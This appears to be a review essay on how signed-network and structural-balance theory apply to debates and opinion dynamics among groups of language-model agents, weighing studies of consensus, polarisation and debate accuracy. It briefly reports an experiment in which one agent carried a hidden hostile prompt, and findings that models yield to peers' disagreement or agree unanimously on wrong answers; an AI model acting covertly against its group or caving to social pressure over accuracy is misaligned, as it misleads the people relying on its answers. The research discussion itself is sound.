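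A related lemma gives a condition for the matrix to have only one zero eigenvalue, which would guarantee a unique consensus. But the matrix always has at least two, because it leaves both equal scores and scores proportional to the expertise weights unchanged.

The repair algorithm can also delete critical links. If it deletes all of them, the group could reach agreement, but ordinary averaging would then explain the result.

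### What an accuracy of zero can show

Javed tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on two sets of school-level maths problems, GSM8K and SVAMP. The published table covers only Llama, with five agents in each group:

| Set-up | GSM8K accuracy | SVAMP accuracy | Convergence rate | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 78.1% | 71.2% | Not applicable | 1 |
| Majority vote without discussion | 84.5% | 76.8% | 100% | 1 |
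| Every agent criticises every other | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% | Over 50 |
| Overlapping groups of three, with repair | 92.4% | 86.3% | 100% | 14.2 |

The 0.0% accuracy probably reflects the scoring. Javed does not explain how the experiment scored groups that never agreed, but if it counted them as wrong, a convergence rate of zero guarantees an accuracy of zero, regardless of how many agents held the right answer. It would be very surprising if five agents that each solve 78% of the problems alone never produced a correct majority.

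Another experiment avoids this problem by taking a majority vote whether or not the agents agree. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told three open models that all relations among them were negative. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, this cut the rate of unanimous agreement by 41% to 54% compared with a debate that mentioned no relations, but reduced accuracy by only 8% to 14%.

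Even if the agents really failed to agree, that would not support Javed's equations. A network of five mutual critics has the eigenvalues 3, 3, 3, 3 and 8, not the several zeros that Javed reports, so the scores should quickly converge to zero, and so should their variance. Instead, the variance levelled off at about 92. It is also unclear what the scores measured, since the answer to a GSM8K problem is a number and Javed does not say which two words the log-odds compared.

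The 92.4% is hard to interpret for a different reason. In the repaired groups, one agent had a hidden hostile prompt. The repair came at round 60, and the groups took another 14.2 rounds on average to agree. Besides the repair, they differed from the majority vote in who read whom and how long they talked. Javed does not report the accuracy of the same network without the repair, or the wording used to make the repair, so the gain cannot be credited to a change in eigenvalues.

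### Signs inferred from written answers

*Conflict-Aware Multi-Agent Reasoning via Signed Graph Modeling* puts signed graphs to a more practical use. It presents SIGMA, a system meant to stop a wrong majority from outvoting a correct minority. By default, three models answer a question independently. If they all agree, SIGMA returns their answer. Otherwise it takes five steps:

1. A model labels each pair of responses as support, contradiction or uncertain, and states its confidence.
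2. It checks one pair again. If the two labels differ, the pair becomes uncertain.
3. SIGMA sorts the responses into groups, keeping supporting responses together and contradictory ones apart.
4. A representative of one group challenges a representative of another, who replies.
5. A judge compares the evidence and picks an answer, without using the size of the groups as a sign of correctness.

SIGMA uses structural balance only in its second step, where it gives each pair of responses in an unbalanced triad a higher priority for the second check. With the default settings, there are only three responses, which form a single triad. All three pairs receive the same increase in priority, so balance affects neither which pairs SIGMA checks nor the result.

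Negative links have no effect on the groups either, if each response contains a valid answer. SIGMA does not allow supporting links between responses with different answers, and it splits responses into as many groups as it can without separating those that support each other. Responses with different answers therefore end up in different groups whether the link between them is negative or uncertain.

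One test of SIGMA replaced every contradiction with uncertainty, using DeepSeek-V3.2 on MMLU-Pro and on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The full system did best on both, but the paper shows the differences only in a chart. By SIGMA's own rules, the change should have left the groups the same, so it could affect only which groups debated and which disagreements the judge saw as unresolved.

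On six benchmarks, SIGMA averaged 89.37%, compared with 88.53% and 88.30% for the two best rival systems and 83.95% for a single model. Its lead over the best rival was 1.87 percentage points on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) but only 0.03 points on MultiArith (arithmetic problems). The paper gives no margins of error, and the gains come from the whole system, including the judge.

The graph in the paper's detailed example contained no negative links, so the example does not depend on opposition. Two models chose the wrong answer, B, and one chose the right answer, G. After the challenge, one of the models that had chosen B switched to G, and the judge also chose G.

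SIGMA builds its groups from answers the models have already given, so the groups cannot forecast those answers. It also does not rebuild the graph after the challenge, so it never checks whether the groups last.

### Friendly and hostile ties between models

Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, asks how signs change when models choose them. Three copies of a model each started with a positive or negative tie to each of the other two, giving six ties and 64 possible starting patterns. Cisneros-Velarde ran each pattern ten times, with ten rounds per run. In each round, every agent learned about the current ties and decided whether its own should be positive or negative.

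The prompts presented a tie as a relationship, an appraisal or an opinion. They also described either an agent's own tie to the third party (the "homophily" version) or the third party's tie to the agent (the "influence" version).

A triad counted as balanced if all ties were mutual and the agents formed one camp, two camps or three mutually hostile camps. Only five of the 64 starting patterns (7.8%) meet this condition. After ten rounds, the share of balanced triads was:

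| Type of tie and version | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship, homophily | 76.6% | 5.6% | Refused to answer |
| Relationship, influence | 87.5% | 25.6% | 9.4% |
| Appraisal, homophily | 100% | 44.2% | 23.4% |
| Appraisal, influence | 54.7% | 0% | 7.8% |
| Opinion, homophily | 18.8% | 98.4% | 10.9% |
| Opinion, influence | 26.9% | 56.3% | 7.8% |

The wording strongly affected the results. Changing "appraisal" to "opinion" lowered the share from 100% to 18.8% for the larger Llama model and raised it from 44.2% to 98.4% for the smaller one. A general preference for balance should not depend so much on near-synonyms. In two versions, Mistral's share was the same at the end as at the start, as it would be if the model never changed a tie.

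Most of the Llama models' balanced triads had only friendly ties, so they formed one camp, and the two-camp theorem would predict agreement. General friendliness could produce this without any preference for balance. For example, if each tie independently had a 92% chance of being positive, 61% of triads would be entirely friendly. However, there is some evidence that the pattern of ties also mattered. In the version where Cisneros-Velarde found 100% balance, 13.8% of Llama 3 70B's explanations mentioned "dissonance", and the sample explanations used the word to justify removing an inconsistency.

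Balance was much rarer in larger groups of the same model. Llama 3 70B reached it in 10 of 60 runs with six agents and in 2 of 60 with ten.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), a critical review of social simulations with language models, suggests that the effect arises partly because the models recognize the experiment. All the leading models tested could identify the theory behind the prompts. The researchers then repeated the experiment with Llama 3 70B, but gave the agents personalities and made them infer the other agents' ties from conversation. The share of balanced triads fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. Agents often noticed that two of their friends were enemies, but stayed friends with both.

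Most of this fall came from hiding the ties. Hiding them makes the theory harder to recognise, but it also removes information the agents need to create balance, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

These agents had no question to answer, so the results concern their ties rather than their beliefs. The results suggest that an experimenter who wants two hostile camps should assign the signs and keep repeating them, because some models drift towards friendly ties when they choose the signs themselves.

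### Assigned signs and final answers

Shen and colleagues came closest to a direct test, because they assigned the signs and recorded the answers. Each prompt gave every pair of agents a score of 1 or -1 for attitude, trust or influence. Three different models answered a question, read one another's responses and revised their answers twice.

With the open models on MMLU-Pro, negative influence scores made agreement much less common. When agents initially disagreed on a question, they became unanimous 33.8% of the time if all scores were negative and 76.9% of the time if all were positive. On a sample of 100 questions, this gap stayed between 32 and 43 percentage points when the researchers reworded or reordered the instructions.

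The effect did not carry over to every model. In a team of GPT models, all-positive scores raised the rate of agreement on exam questions in only one of six comparisons. When the prompts described every relation as neutral, agreement and accuracy on exam questions were lower than with no description in all 12 comparisons. A signed network cannot represent this difference, because in the theory a link of strength zero is the same as no link.

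The theory also mainly predicts that three mutual critics will end up undecided, rather than agree less often, and a multiple-choice answer cannot show indecision. A better test would use one positive link and two negative ones. This network is balanced, so the two allies should end up agreeing with each other and disagreeing with the third agent. Shen and colleagues' design covers all three positions of the positive link, but they report how often all three agents agreed, not which two agreed when the third did not.

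So none of these studies compares the camps the theory predicts with the final answers. Yazici and colleagues compared forecasts with final opinions, but only in groups without negative links.

The comparison would need little more than a record of who agreed with whom. If the signs had no effect, the allies would be the agreeing pair in one-third of two-to-one splits, provided that each pair of models served as the allies equally often and such splits were equally common in each arrangement. A much higher share would show that the signs matter, but the allies might agree only because of their positive link. Repeating the debates without mentioning any relation to the third agent could show whether hostility adds anything.

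## When groups of AI agents split

Several researchers have watched camps form or dissolve in groups of AI agents. Most did not assign signs to the agents' relations, but their experiments can still show whether a split needs hostile links.

A group can be divided in its views or in its relations. *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), a review of the field, calls a division in views opinion polarisation. It calls a division in relations network polarisation, where relations are mostly friendly within each group and mostly hostile between groups. The two divisions need not coincide, but the two-camp theorem describes cases where they do because the signs of the links determine the views. A split therefore supports the theorem only if the members of a camp agree because of their links, and not simply because they started with the same view.

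### Instructions to resist

Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) reported an early example of a split among AI agents in *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*. Ten copies of GPT-3.5 played people with different backgrounds and discussed 15 topics with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. Two agents started at each of five opinions, from -2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). In each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another read it and gave its opinion, so each agent read about ten tweets.

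Some prompts also told the agents to show confirmation bias. The weak version made them less likely to believe information that contradicted their beliefs, and the strong version told them to "completely dismiss" it. Chuang and colleagues measured the spread of opinions by their standard deviation, which was 1.49 at the start. An even split between the two extremes would have raised it to 2.11. Averaged over the topics, the final spread was:

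| Confirmation bias | False version of the claim | True version of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Weak | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Strong | 1.24 | 1.52 |

The strong instruction mostly preserved the initial disagreement. The spread of opinions rose clearly above its starting value, to 1.65, only when agents discussed the true version of the claim and kept a summary of their experiences instead of a full record. Agents who accept only supporting arguments may become more extreme without any influence from opponents. Two opposing camps and opinions scattered evenly along the scale can also have the same standard deviation.

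An agent that dismisses a message has a link of strength zero to its sender, not a negative one. This also describes Yang's two communities, which barely moved under similar prompts. Even the strong instruction did not remove the model's own leaning. When the claims were false, the average opinion still fell from 0 to -0.9, compared with -1.33 without the instruction. Opinions also drifted towards the truth when Chuang and colleagues questioned the agents repeatedly without letting them interact.

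### Camps that survive contact

Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, placed 100 agents in networks with different levels of homophily, the tendency to link with the like-minded. The scale runs from 0, where every link joins agents with opposite views, to 1, where every link joins agents with the same view. The agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Half started at "strongly agree" and half at "strongly disagree", the ends of a seven-point scale.

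In each of 100 rounds, every agent heard an argument from a random neighbour and chose to accept, reject or ignore it. Accepting moved the agent one step towards the neighbour's opinion, and rejecting moved it one step away. The researchers ran each design ten times with Llama 3.2 3B and ten times with Gemma 3 4B, and tracked the share of agents holding each opinion.

The Gemma agents stayed split about 50 to 50 at every level of homophily, even when they met only opponents. When the population started with 70 or 90 agents against the claim, those proportions also lasted. Most Llama populations moved towards agreement with the claim, and did so fastest when many links connected opponents. With only opponents as neighbours, Llama agents shifted strongly towards agreement even when 90 of the 100 had started at "strongly disagree".

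The Gemma agents formed the same camps in every network, so the camps followed the starting views and not the links. Taken alone, the result from the network where all links join opponents seems to support the two-camp theorem, because that network has only negative links and is balanced, so agents who start at exact opposites should stay there.

The design also hides any repulsion, because an agent at the end of the scale cannot move further out, so rejecting an argument has the same effect as ignoring it. The program, not the models, set the rule that rejection pushes an agent away, and Cau, Failla and Rossetti did not test a version without it. The prompt was also confusing, because it described the third option as ignoring the agent's own "original opinion", while the program treated it as ignoring the neighbour.

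A second version of the experiment gives better evidence against negative links. In this version, each agent's prompt included the distribution of opinions among its neighbours. The Gemma agents, which had hardly moved before, shifted towards agreement when many links connected the two groups. Even a minority of ten supporters, whose neighbours were all opponents, won over a substantial part of the population. If the links had been negative, an opponent who learned that all its neighbours supported the claim should have become more opposed to it.

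At complete homophily, the published rules should allow no movement, because agents with equal opinions do not change and no agent has a neighbour from the other camp. The Llama camps nevertheless lost members to the middle of the scale. Probably some links between the camps remained, or the program departed from the published rules. Each level of homophily also had only one network, so chance features of that network may have affected the results.

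An earlier experiment with the same paradox shows how much the outcome depends on the model. In Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025), *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*, 140 copies of Mistral-7B or Llama-3-8B, any of which could interact, ran for up to 100 rounds. About half started at each end of the scale. Populations of both models ended up agreeing with the statement whether it said that the ship was the same or different, so they were leaning towards the answer "agree" rather than towards a view about the ship.

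In a third set-up, every agent started on the disagreeing side. The Llama agents stayed there, but most Mistral agents crossed to the agreeing side. An agent that accepts an argument can move only towards a view that someone already holds, so the population could cross the middle only if agents rejected disagreeing views and moved away from them. This movement away helped to create agreement because the Mistral agents rejected mainly one side's arguments.

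### Contact with the like-minded

Homophily made little difference to Gemma, but selective contact affects polarisation in some AI populations. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) repeats an earlier echo-chamber experiment and reports averages over five runs. The population became more polarised when agents saw neighbours with similar beliefs. Final polarisation was much lower when they saw neighbours with opposing beliefs. If opposing beliefs strongly repelled the agents, this contact should have increased polarisation.

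*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect. One agent at a time wrote a post, and its readers then updated their opinions on a scale from -1 to +1. Recommendation algorithms added links or extra readers, favouring agents with shared contacts and, in some versions, similar opinions. The algorithms raised the variance of opinions by up to 0.12, where the maximum possible variance is 1. Readers who already agreed with the author of a post also became more extreme more often. This suggests that contact between like-minded agents can widen a split without any hostility.

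The agents in this study also responded differently to neutral and aggressive messages that expressed the same stance. The opposing and repelling rules use only a message's stance, so they can represent this difference only if tone changes the sign or strength of a link.

*Agent-based Modeling* (2026) cites a study in which polarisation emerged in networks that thousands of AI agents had formed themselves. Because the agents chose their own contacts, it is harder to tell whether they came to agree with those contacts or chose ones who already shared their views.

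Strong polarisation does not require agents to link mainly to like-minded agents either. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) examines Chirper, a social network of AI agents, and infers each agent's political leaning from its posts. Chirper's polarisation score is 0.78, compared with 0.33 to 0.42 in human networks. But its assortativity, the tendency of linked accounts to be alike, is only 0.13, compared with 0.58 among people, so an agent's links are a poor guide to its views.

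### Personality prompts

A population can also split when no agent has instructions about any other. In *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran 991 simulations of a social network, most with 100 agents and 30 rounds. Llama 3.1 8B was the main model, and several Qwen and Llama models served as checks. Prompts gave each agent a level for each of five personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and other negative emotions). The agents could post, reply, like, follow and unfollow, and every five rounds they privately reported their opinions on a scale from -3 to +3.

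Most populations settled on one side. On gun control, a typical population of highly agreeable agents ended up split 98 to 2, but a typical population of highly neurotic agents ended up split 51 to 49. The average variance of opinion was 0.30 in the agreeable populations, 2.71 in the neurotic ones and 1.34 in the baseline, where average trait levels were moderate.

Isolation does not explain the neurotic camps. About 18% of replies in these populations went to agents on the opposing side, compared with 17% in the baseline. Across the main model's runs, agents linked in the follower network were no more alike in opinion than others. When Bin Tareaf removed the part of the recommendation algorithm that favoured similar opinions, 33 of 36 measured effects of personality kept their direction.

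The network could not have predicted the split, because it had no negative links and the same traits led to different outcomes on different topics. When Bin Tareaf repeated the experiment with six topics, opinions in neurotic populations moved apart on five of them but converged on immigration. More openness to new ideas also increased the variance of opinion among disagreeable agents but reduced it among agreeable ones, a pattern that appeared in three of the four models that passed the personality checks.

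Part of the stability may have come from the survey, which could have anchored agents by reminding them of their previous answer and the average opinion they had seen. Without the reminders, 29 of 36 effects kept their direction, although opinions became more extreme.

Bin Tareaf separates the spread of opinions from segregation, meaning how little the two sides interact. Populations with more varied personalities had a wider spread but more contact between opponents. Agreeable populations had a narrow spread, but only 25 of 598 replies went to the opposing side, compared with 72 of 435 in the baseline. Spread and segregation can therefore change in opposite directions, which a single polarisation score can hide.

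The agents also estimated real-world quantities, such as economic statistics, and chose between two candidates when each agent had only part of the evidence. No measure of polarisation predicted worse performance. Populations with more replies between opponents made more accurate estimates, but the correlation fell from 0.41 to 0.24 after adjusting for individual accuracy and the variety of estimates and personalities. Among populations with the same mix of personalities, the association was too weak to distinguish from chance. Discussion had little effect, since private estimates barely changed and groups chose the better candidate only about 12% of the time.

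### Assigned roles and hostile relations

Giving agents different roles doesn't necessarily split them into camps. *The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025) had two copies of Llama 3.2 3B debate 362 topics, many of them controversial, under a neutral moderator. One copy played an analyst who sought the truth, and the other an ethicist who sought to persuade. Reza measured agreement by converting their final positions into vectors and calculating the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven.

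These numbers probably overstate the agreement. Two texts about the same subject can be similar even if they take opposite sides. Reza's own example of a polarising debate, about film critics, ended at 0.770, not far below the average. The roles of analyst and ethicist also did not require the debaters to disagree.

In a second experiment, two copies of gpt-oss-20B debated 100 topics for five rounds, each in the role of a contrarian who wants to persuade. Many of these debates ended with similarities between 0.3 and 0.7. The first experiment used a different model, so the role may not explain the whole change. When a moderator instructed to build consensus replaced the neutral one, most debates ended between 0.8 and 0.95.

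This result is the closest match to a signed-network prediction. If the moderator has positive links to both contrarians, the three form a triangle with one negative link. Under the repelling rule, a shared ally can bring two opponents together if the negative link between them is weak enough. Under the opposing rule, both end up undecided, which could also make their final statements similar. The similarity score cannot distinguish these outcomes, and the moderator's requests for common ground could have made the statements similar without any network.

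The effect of role instructions may also wear off. According to *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), earlier work found that agents told to argue a perspective drifted towards the model's own biases. Qian found that hostile instructions changed agents' replies much more than their answers.

Questions with a known answer show more clearly what hostile instructions do. In Shen and colleagues' three-agent debates on exam questions, we can calculate how initial disagreements ended from the published rates of agreement and correctness. These figures are for the team of open models whose prompts described how agents influence one another:

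| Relations | All agree on the right answer | All agree on a wrong answer | Still divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| All negative | 23% | 11% | 66% |
| All positive | 45% | 32% | 23% |

Negative relations reduced agreement on right answers by 22 percentage points and on wrong answers by 21. This is consistent with agents resisting agreement in general rather than spotting mistakes.

But the agents did not follow either signed rule. On a yes-or-no claim, the opposing rule would leave three mutual critics undecided, and the repelling rule, if repulsion were strong, would leave them split two to one. Neither rule turns disagreement into shared certainty, yet a third of the hostile groups became unanimous. In a smaller test with 100 questions, Shen and colleagues reworded the prompt so that a negative score meant moving away from another agent's recommendations. That instruction is close to the repelling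 rule, but 31% of the initial disagreements still ended in unanimity.

### Telling the causes apart

The possible causes predict different final patterns and different effects of contact between the camps:

| Cause | Description as a network | Predicted final pattern | Effect of more contact between camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned sides | Agents that listen to nobody | The assigned views | None |
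| Instructions to resist | Links between opponents near zero | Starting views persist or change slowly | Little |
| Selective contact | Positive links within separate groups | Each group agrees on its own view | Narrows the gap |
| Stubborn first answers | Positive links and a pull to the first answer | A smaller gap remains | Narrows the gap |
| Two teams, opposing rule | Negative links between teams | Exact opposites | Usually speeds up the split |
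| Two teams, strong repelling rule | Negative links between teams | Opposite extremes | Speeds up the split |

The echo-chamber experiment fits selective contact, because seeing opponents reduced polarisation. The confirmation-bias prompts fit resistance. The Gemma camps fit either resistance or very stubborn first answers, since contact alone made no difference. In general, stubborn first answers are a less likely cause of large splits, because most fitted models gave them little weight. The neurotic populations do not fit any category in the table well, but they had no signed links that could have determined who joined which camp. None of these experiments shows models moving apart because they had more contact with opponents.

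Researchers could separate the effect of link signs from that of starting opinions by putting agents with both opinions on each team. Suppose 50 agents start at +1, supporting the claim, and 50 start at -1, opposing it. One team has 40 supporters and 10 opponents, and the other has the reverse. All agents read one another, with positive links within each team and negative links between teams. The opposing rule takes the first team to 0.6 and the second to -0.6, so the 10 agents in each team's minority must change sides. If the agents behave like the Gemma population, all 20 will stay where they started.

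## Does adversarial debate reach correct answers?

Predicting how a debate settles is different from predicting whether its answer is correct, because models can all agree on a wrong answer, and if they split into two opposed camps, at most one camp is right. Even without debate, a majority vote among several models usually beats a single model because it cancels some of their errors. Debate improves on voting only if the models' answers after reading one another's responses are more accurate than a majority vote on their first answers.

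### Why expected belief stays constant

Choi and colleagues built a mathematical model of peer debate in which debate adds nothing on average. Each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. To answer, it draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution based on its counts, then draws an answer from those probabilities, so its overall chance of giving an answer equals that answer's share of its total count. After each round, the agent reads its own answer and its neighbours' answers, and adds 1 to the matching count for each one.

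Suppose five identical agents face a yes-or-no question and all read one another. Each has a count of 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 0.6. On average, three of the five answers will be right, which raises the counts to 6 and 4 and leaves the belief at 0.6. More generally, if an agent with belief p and total count A reads n answers from agents with the same belief, then

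expected new belief = (Ap + np)/(A + n) = p

Such a process is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its present one. The belief in a single debate can still change. If four of the five answers happen to be right, it rises to 0.7, and if only two are right, it falls to 0.5. Later rounds build on these chance changes, but the gains and losses cancel out over many debates.

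In expectation, the update is a DeGroot average whose weights change over time. In the example, agents give the new answers a weight of 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second and 1/4 in the third. All these weights are positive and depend only on how many answers an agent has already counted.

Voting does improve accuracy in this model. If each of the five agents is right 60% of the time and they answer independently, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. Choi and colleagues prove that this figure approaches 100% as the group grows, if the right answer is the most likely one. Debate can undo part of the benefit. After one round in the example, the average belief is still 0.6, but a new vote is right only 66.7% of the time, because all five agents have read the same five answers and their errors are no longer independent.

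### What would break the result

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. This holds when identical agents all read one another, but it can fail on a line or a ring. Suppose four agents sit in a ring, each with a count of 1 for both answers, and only Agent 1 answers correctly. Agent 1 and its two neighbours move to a belief of 0.4 in the correct answer, while Agent 3, opposite Agent 1, moves to 0.2. In the next round, Agent 3 should rise to 0.25 on average and its two neighbours should fall to 0.375. The group's average belief stays at 0.35, so the group does not become more accurate.

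A more important assumption is that right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. If each right answer added 2 to the count and each wrong one added 1, the expected belief in the five-agent example would rise from 0.60 to 0.68 in one round. If wrong answers counted double instead, it would fall to 0.51. The theorem therefore shows that debate can help only with some bias towards the truth, which the counting rule leaves out.

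To test how much such a bias could help, Choi and colleagues kept each agent's answer unchanged once it was correct. With Qwen2.5 7B, average accuracy after five rounds was 82.9%, compared with about 71% in ordinary debate. This method needs an answer key, so the result only shows how much accuracy such a bias could add.

### Debate compared with a vote

Choi and colleagues also compared debate with voting on seven tasks, including arithmetic, exam questions and common sense. Each group had five copies of one model, and the debates below let every copy read all the others:

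| Model | One copy alone | Vote without debate | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Voting did better than debate on average, but for Qwen this depends on arithmetic, where the vote was right 99% of the time and the two-round debate 76%. Without arithmetic, Qwen averages 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with debate, while for Llama voting stays ahead by about 2.5 points.

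The arithmetic results also fit the theory poorly. A single Qwen copy got 81% of these problems right, but the debating copies averaged 54% in round 1 and 49% in round 5. If the debating copies' first answers were as accurate as the single copy's, most of the loss came from the first exchange, where the theory predicts no change. On formal logic, Qwen's average accuracy fell in every round, from 49% in the first to 40% in the fifth, perhaps because wrong answers were more persuasive on that task. On most other tasks, average accuracy stayed almost flat, as the theory predicts.

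Debate and voting were about equally accurate for stronger models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, groups of Qwen2.5 32B models scored 94.0% with two rounds of debate and 94.3% with a vote. Three GPT-4 agents did slightly better with debate than with voting on common sense questions and slightly worse on arithmetic.

Whether debate or voting scores higher can depend on how a program extracts answers from the models' text. With an extraction method from earlier research, debate beat voting on GSM8K by 75% to 67%. When Choi and colleagues required every model to state its final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94% to 89%. Some reported benefits of debate may therefore come from debate producing answers that are easier for a program to extract.

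*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that accuracy on logic puzzles rose after debate, by 52% on the smaller puzzles and 32% on the larger ones. It applied a majority vote before and after debate, so voting alone cannot explain the gains. The agents' initial accuracy and team size were the best predictors of success, and moderate initial disagreement also helped. Logic puzzles may favour debate because an agent can check a proposed solution against the rules, which gives right answers an advantage.

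In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), models that debated in pairs outperformed the same models working alone in 19 of 21 settings. The average gain was about 7%. Two models that disagree cannot settle the matter by voting, so this result does not conflict with those of Choi and colleagues.

*Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) reviewed 141 studies and found that in the usual design, every agent reads every other agent's full message and the debate ends with a vote. It concluded that researchers adopted this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with others. The accuracy of debate is much less certain on sparser networks or networks with assigned opponents.

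### What agreement hides

If debate makes models agree without making them more accurate, agreement becomes a worse sign of accuracy. Batra and colleagues found that three rounds of debate brought limited gains in majority accuracy over the first vote. Debating models agreed unanimously on a wrong answer more often than models that reconsidered alone. Over twelve rounds, debate also reduced the number of effectively independent voters.

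*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found that a single round of debate can remove most of the disagreement in a panel. That disagreement is useful because it helps identify difficult questions. The panel's initial accuracy was only 65.3% on questions where it was closely split. An outside check is most valuable on those questions, but after the debate they look like easy ones.

Models can also choose the same answer for incompatible reasons. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, give an example in which three models all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat. Each explains the drug's effect by a different mechanism, and the three explanations exclude one another. To measure how common such mismatches are, Wang and Yang had three copies of Qwen2.5 72B answer about 1,000 medical questions from two collections, before and after one round of debate. A program compared the reasoning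 steps of the copies that had chosen the majority answer:

| | MedQA, before | MedQA, after | MedThink-Bench, before | MedThink-Bench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps that contradict each other | 10.4% | 3.5% | 14.4% | 5.4% |
| Similarity of reasoning (maximum 1) | 0.801 | 0.787 | 0.801 | 0.769 |
| Questions without a majority | 0.4% | 15.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |

After the debate, the copies contradicted one another less, but their reasoning was slightly less similar. Wang and Yang call this the consistency illusion. Accuracy changed by only 0.4 percentage points on MedQA and not at all on MedThink-Bench.

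The fall in contradictions is uncertain because the comparison leaves out questions without a majority, which were probably harder. If every omitted question counted as a complete contradiction, the rate after debate would be higher than among models that did not debate. The rise in questions without a majority is also strange, because a group that averages its opinions should not split further after one exchange, and *Unanimity Without Persuasion* found the opposite effect. Some of these questions may lack a majority because the program could not read every answer, since it sometimes found no reasoning in a reply after the debate.

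Wang and Yang then required each agent to support every claim with a named medical fact and to explicitly agree or disagree with other agents' claims. This raised the similarity of reasoning to about 0.91 on both collections, but accuracy fell by 2.4 points, a change too small to distinguish from chance. Even agreement on reasons is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right.

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, measured how debates unfold as well as how they end. Their agents represented stakeholders in city planning or political figures, and debated for up to five rounds. These questions have no answer key, so the researchers also used 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, with agents in roles such as sceptic and verifier. They scored each debate on four properties:

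- Engagement measures how much agents change their answers, weighted by the quality of their reasoning.
- Responsiveness measures whether agents move towards the rest of the group.
- Influence asymmetry measures how far a few agents account for other agents' changes.
- Balance is high if disagreement shrinks gradually, without sudden collapses or reversals.

On MMLU-Pro, consensus correlated with a correct final answer at only 0.17 to 0.20, depending on the models. The average of the four properties, with asymmetry reversed, correlated at 0.52 to 0.57. When the first majority was wrong, debates with high scores recovered the right answer in 74% of cases, and debates with low scores in 40%.

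This difference partly follows from the definitions. A group can recover from a wrong majority only if some agents change their answers or the moderator overrules them, and answer changes raise the engagement score. The model that rated the quality of reasoning may also have recognised correct answers. Evenly spread influence had the highest correlation of the four properties, 0.50 to 0.55. This fits the condition from averaging theory that no agent's error should keep a large weight, but the study did not vary influence experimentally.

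Debate may barely change models' answers to opinion questions. In Qian's experiment with friendly, neutral and hostile instructions, the models' final answers matched their first ones in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons. Models mostly changed their answers when they gave in completely. After a peer expressed mild disagreement, models that replied with strong agreement switched answers in 55% to 100% of cases, depending on the group, while those that replied with mild disagreement switched in at most 3.1%. These questions have no right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether hostile instructions affect accuracy.

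### Does stronger opposition help?

*Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (2023) tested the effect of opposition by changing how much the models were told to disagree while keeping the models and questions the same. It concluded that a modest level of "tit for tat" worked best. Its standard prompt was mild, reminding debaters that they did not have to agree fully because the aim was to find the correct answer. Debate with this prompt reached 37% accuracy on the paper's counter-intuitive questions, compared with 29.5% for a vote among several answers from the same model.

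A later test was less favourable. Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2023), in *Should we be going MAD?*, compared debate methods on seven sets of questions, mostly with GPT-3.5. On a set of 50 counter-intuitive multiple-choice questions, the best version of the adversarial method scored 52% and the best version of voting scored 56%. Averaged over all seven sets, the adversarial debate's final answers were less accurate than its first speaker's opening answers. Smit and colleagues attribute this to the second debater, whose instructions were to disagree even when the first was right. They found that debate could outperform the other methods when they adjusted how strongly the prompts called for agreement.

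The most detailed experiment of this kind is by Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. They wrote instructions for eight levels of agreeableness. A "troublemaker" at level 1 reasons independently and is willing to disagree, while a "peacemaker" at level 8 seeks harmony even at the cost of accuracy. Pairs of models debated for five rounds in every combination of levels. On CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, the results were:

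| Pair | No instruction | Worst combination | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Qwen3 32B | 83.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0% | 79.0% | 82.1% |

The two Qwen copies did worst when both were peacemakers, and the mixed pair did best when both were troublemakers. On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, the gap between the best and worst combinations reached 5.9 points. Many of the best combinations paired a more agreeable model with a less agreeable one.

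Extreme agreeableness therefore seems to lower accuracy, but the evidence that disagreement raises it is weak. Compared with giving no instruction, the best combination led the Qwen pair to answer only 3 more of the 1,221 questions correctly, and the mixed pair 13 more. Chance could produce such gains when researchers pick the best of dozens of combinations. A single Qwen model scored 85.5%, more than any pair in the table. The troublemaker instruction also calls for independence, which is closer to a weak link in a signed network than to a negative one.

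Yao and colleagues had two copies of Qwen debate without special instructions. When the copies disagreed and one was right, both ended with the right answer in 37% of cases on MMLU-Pro and 18% on CommonsenseQA.

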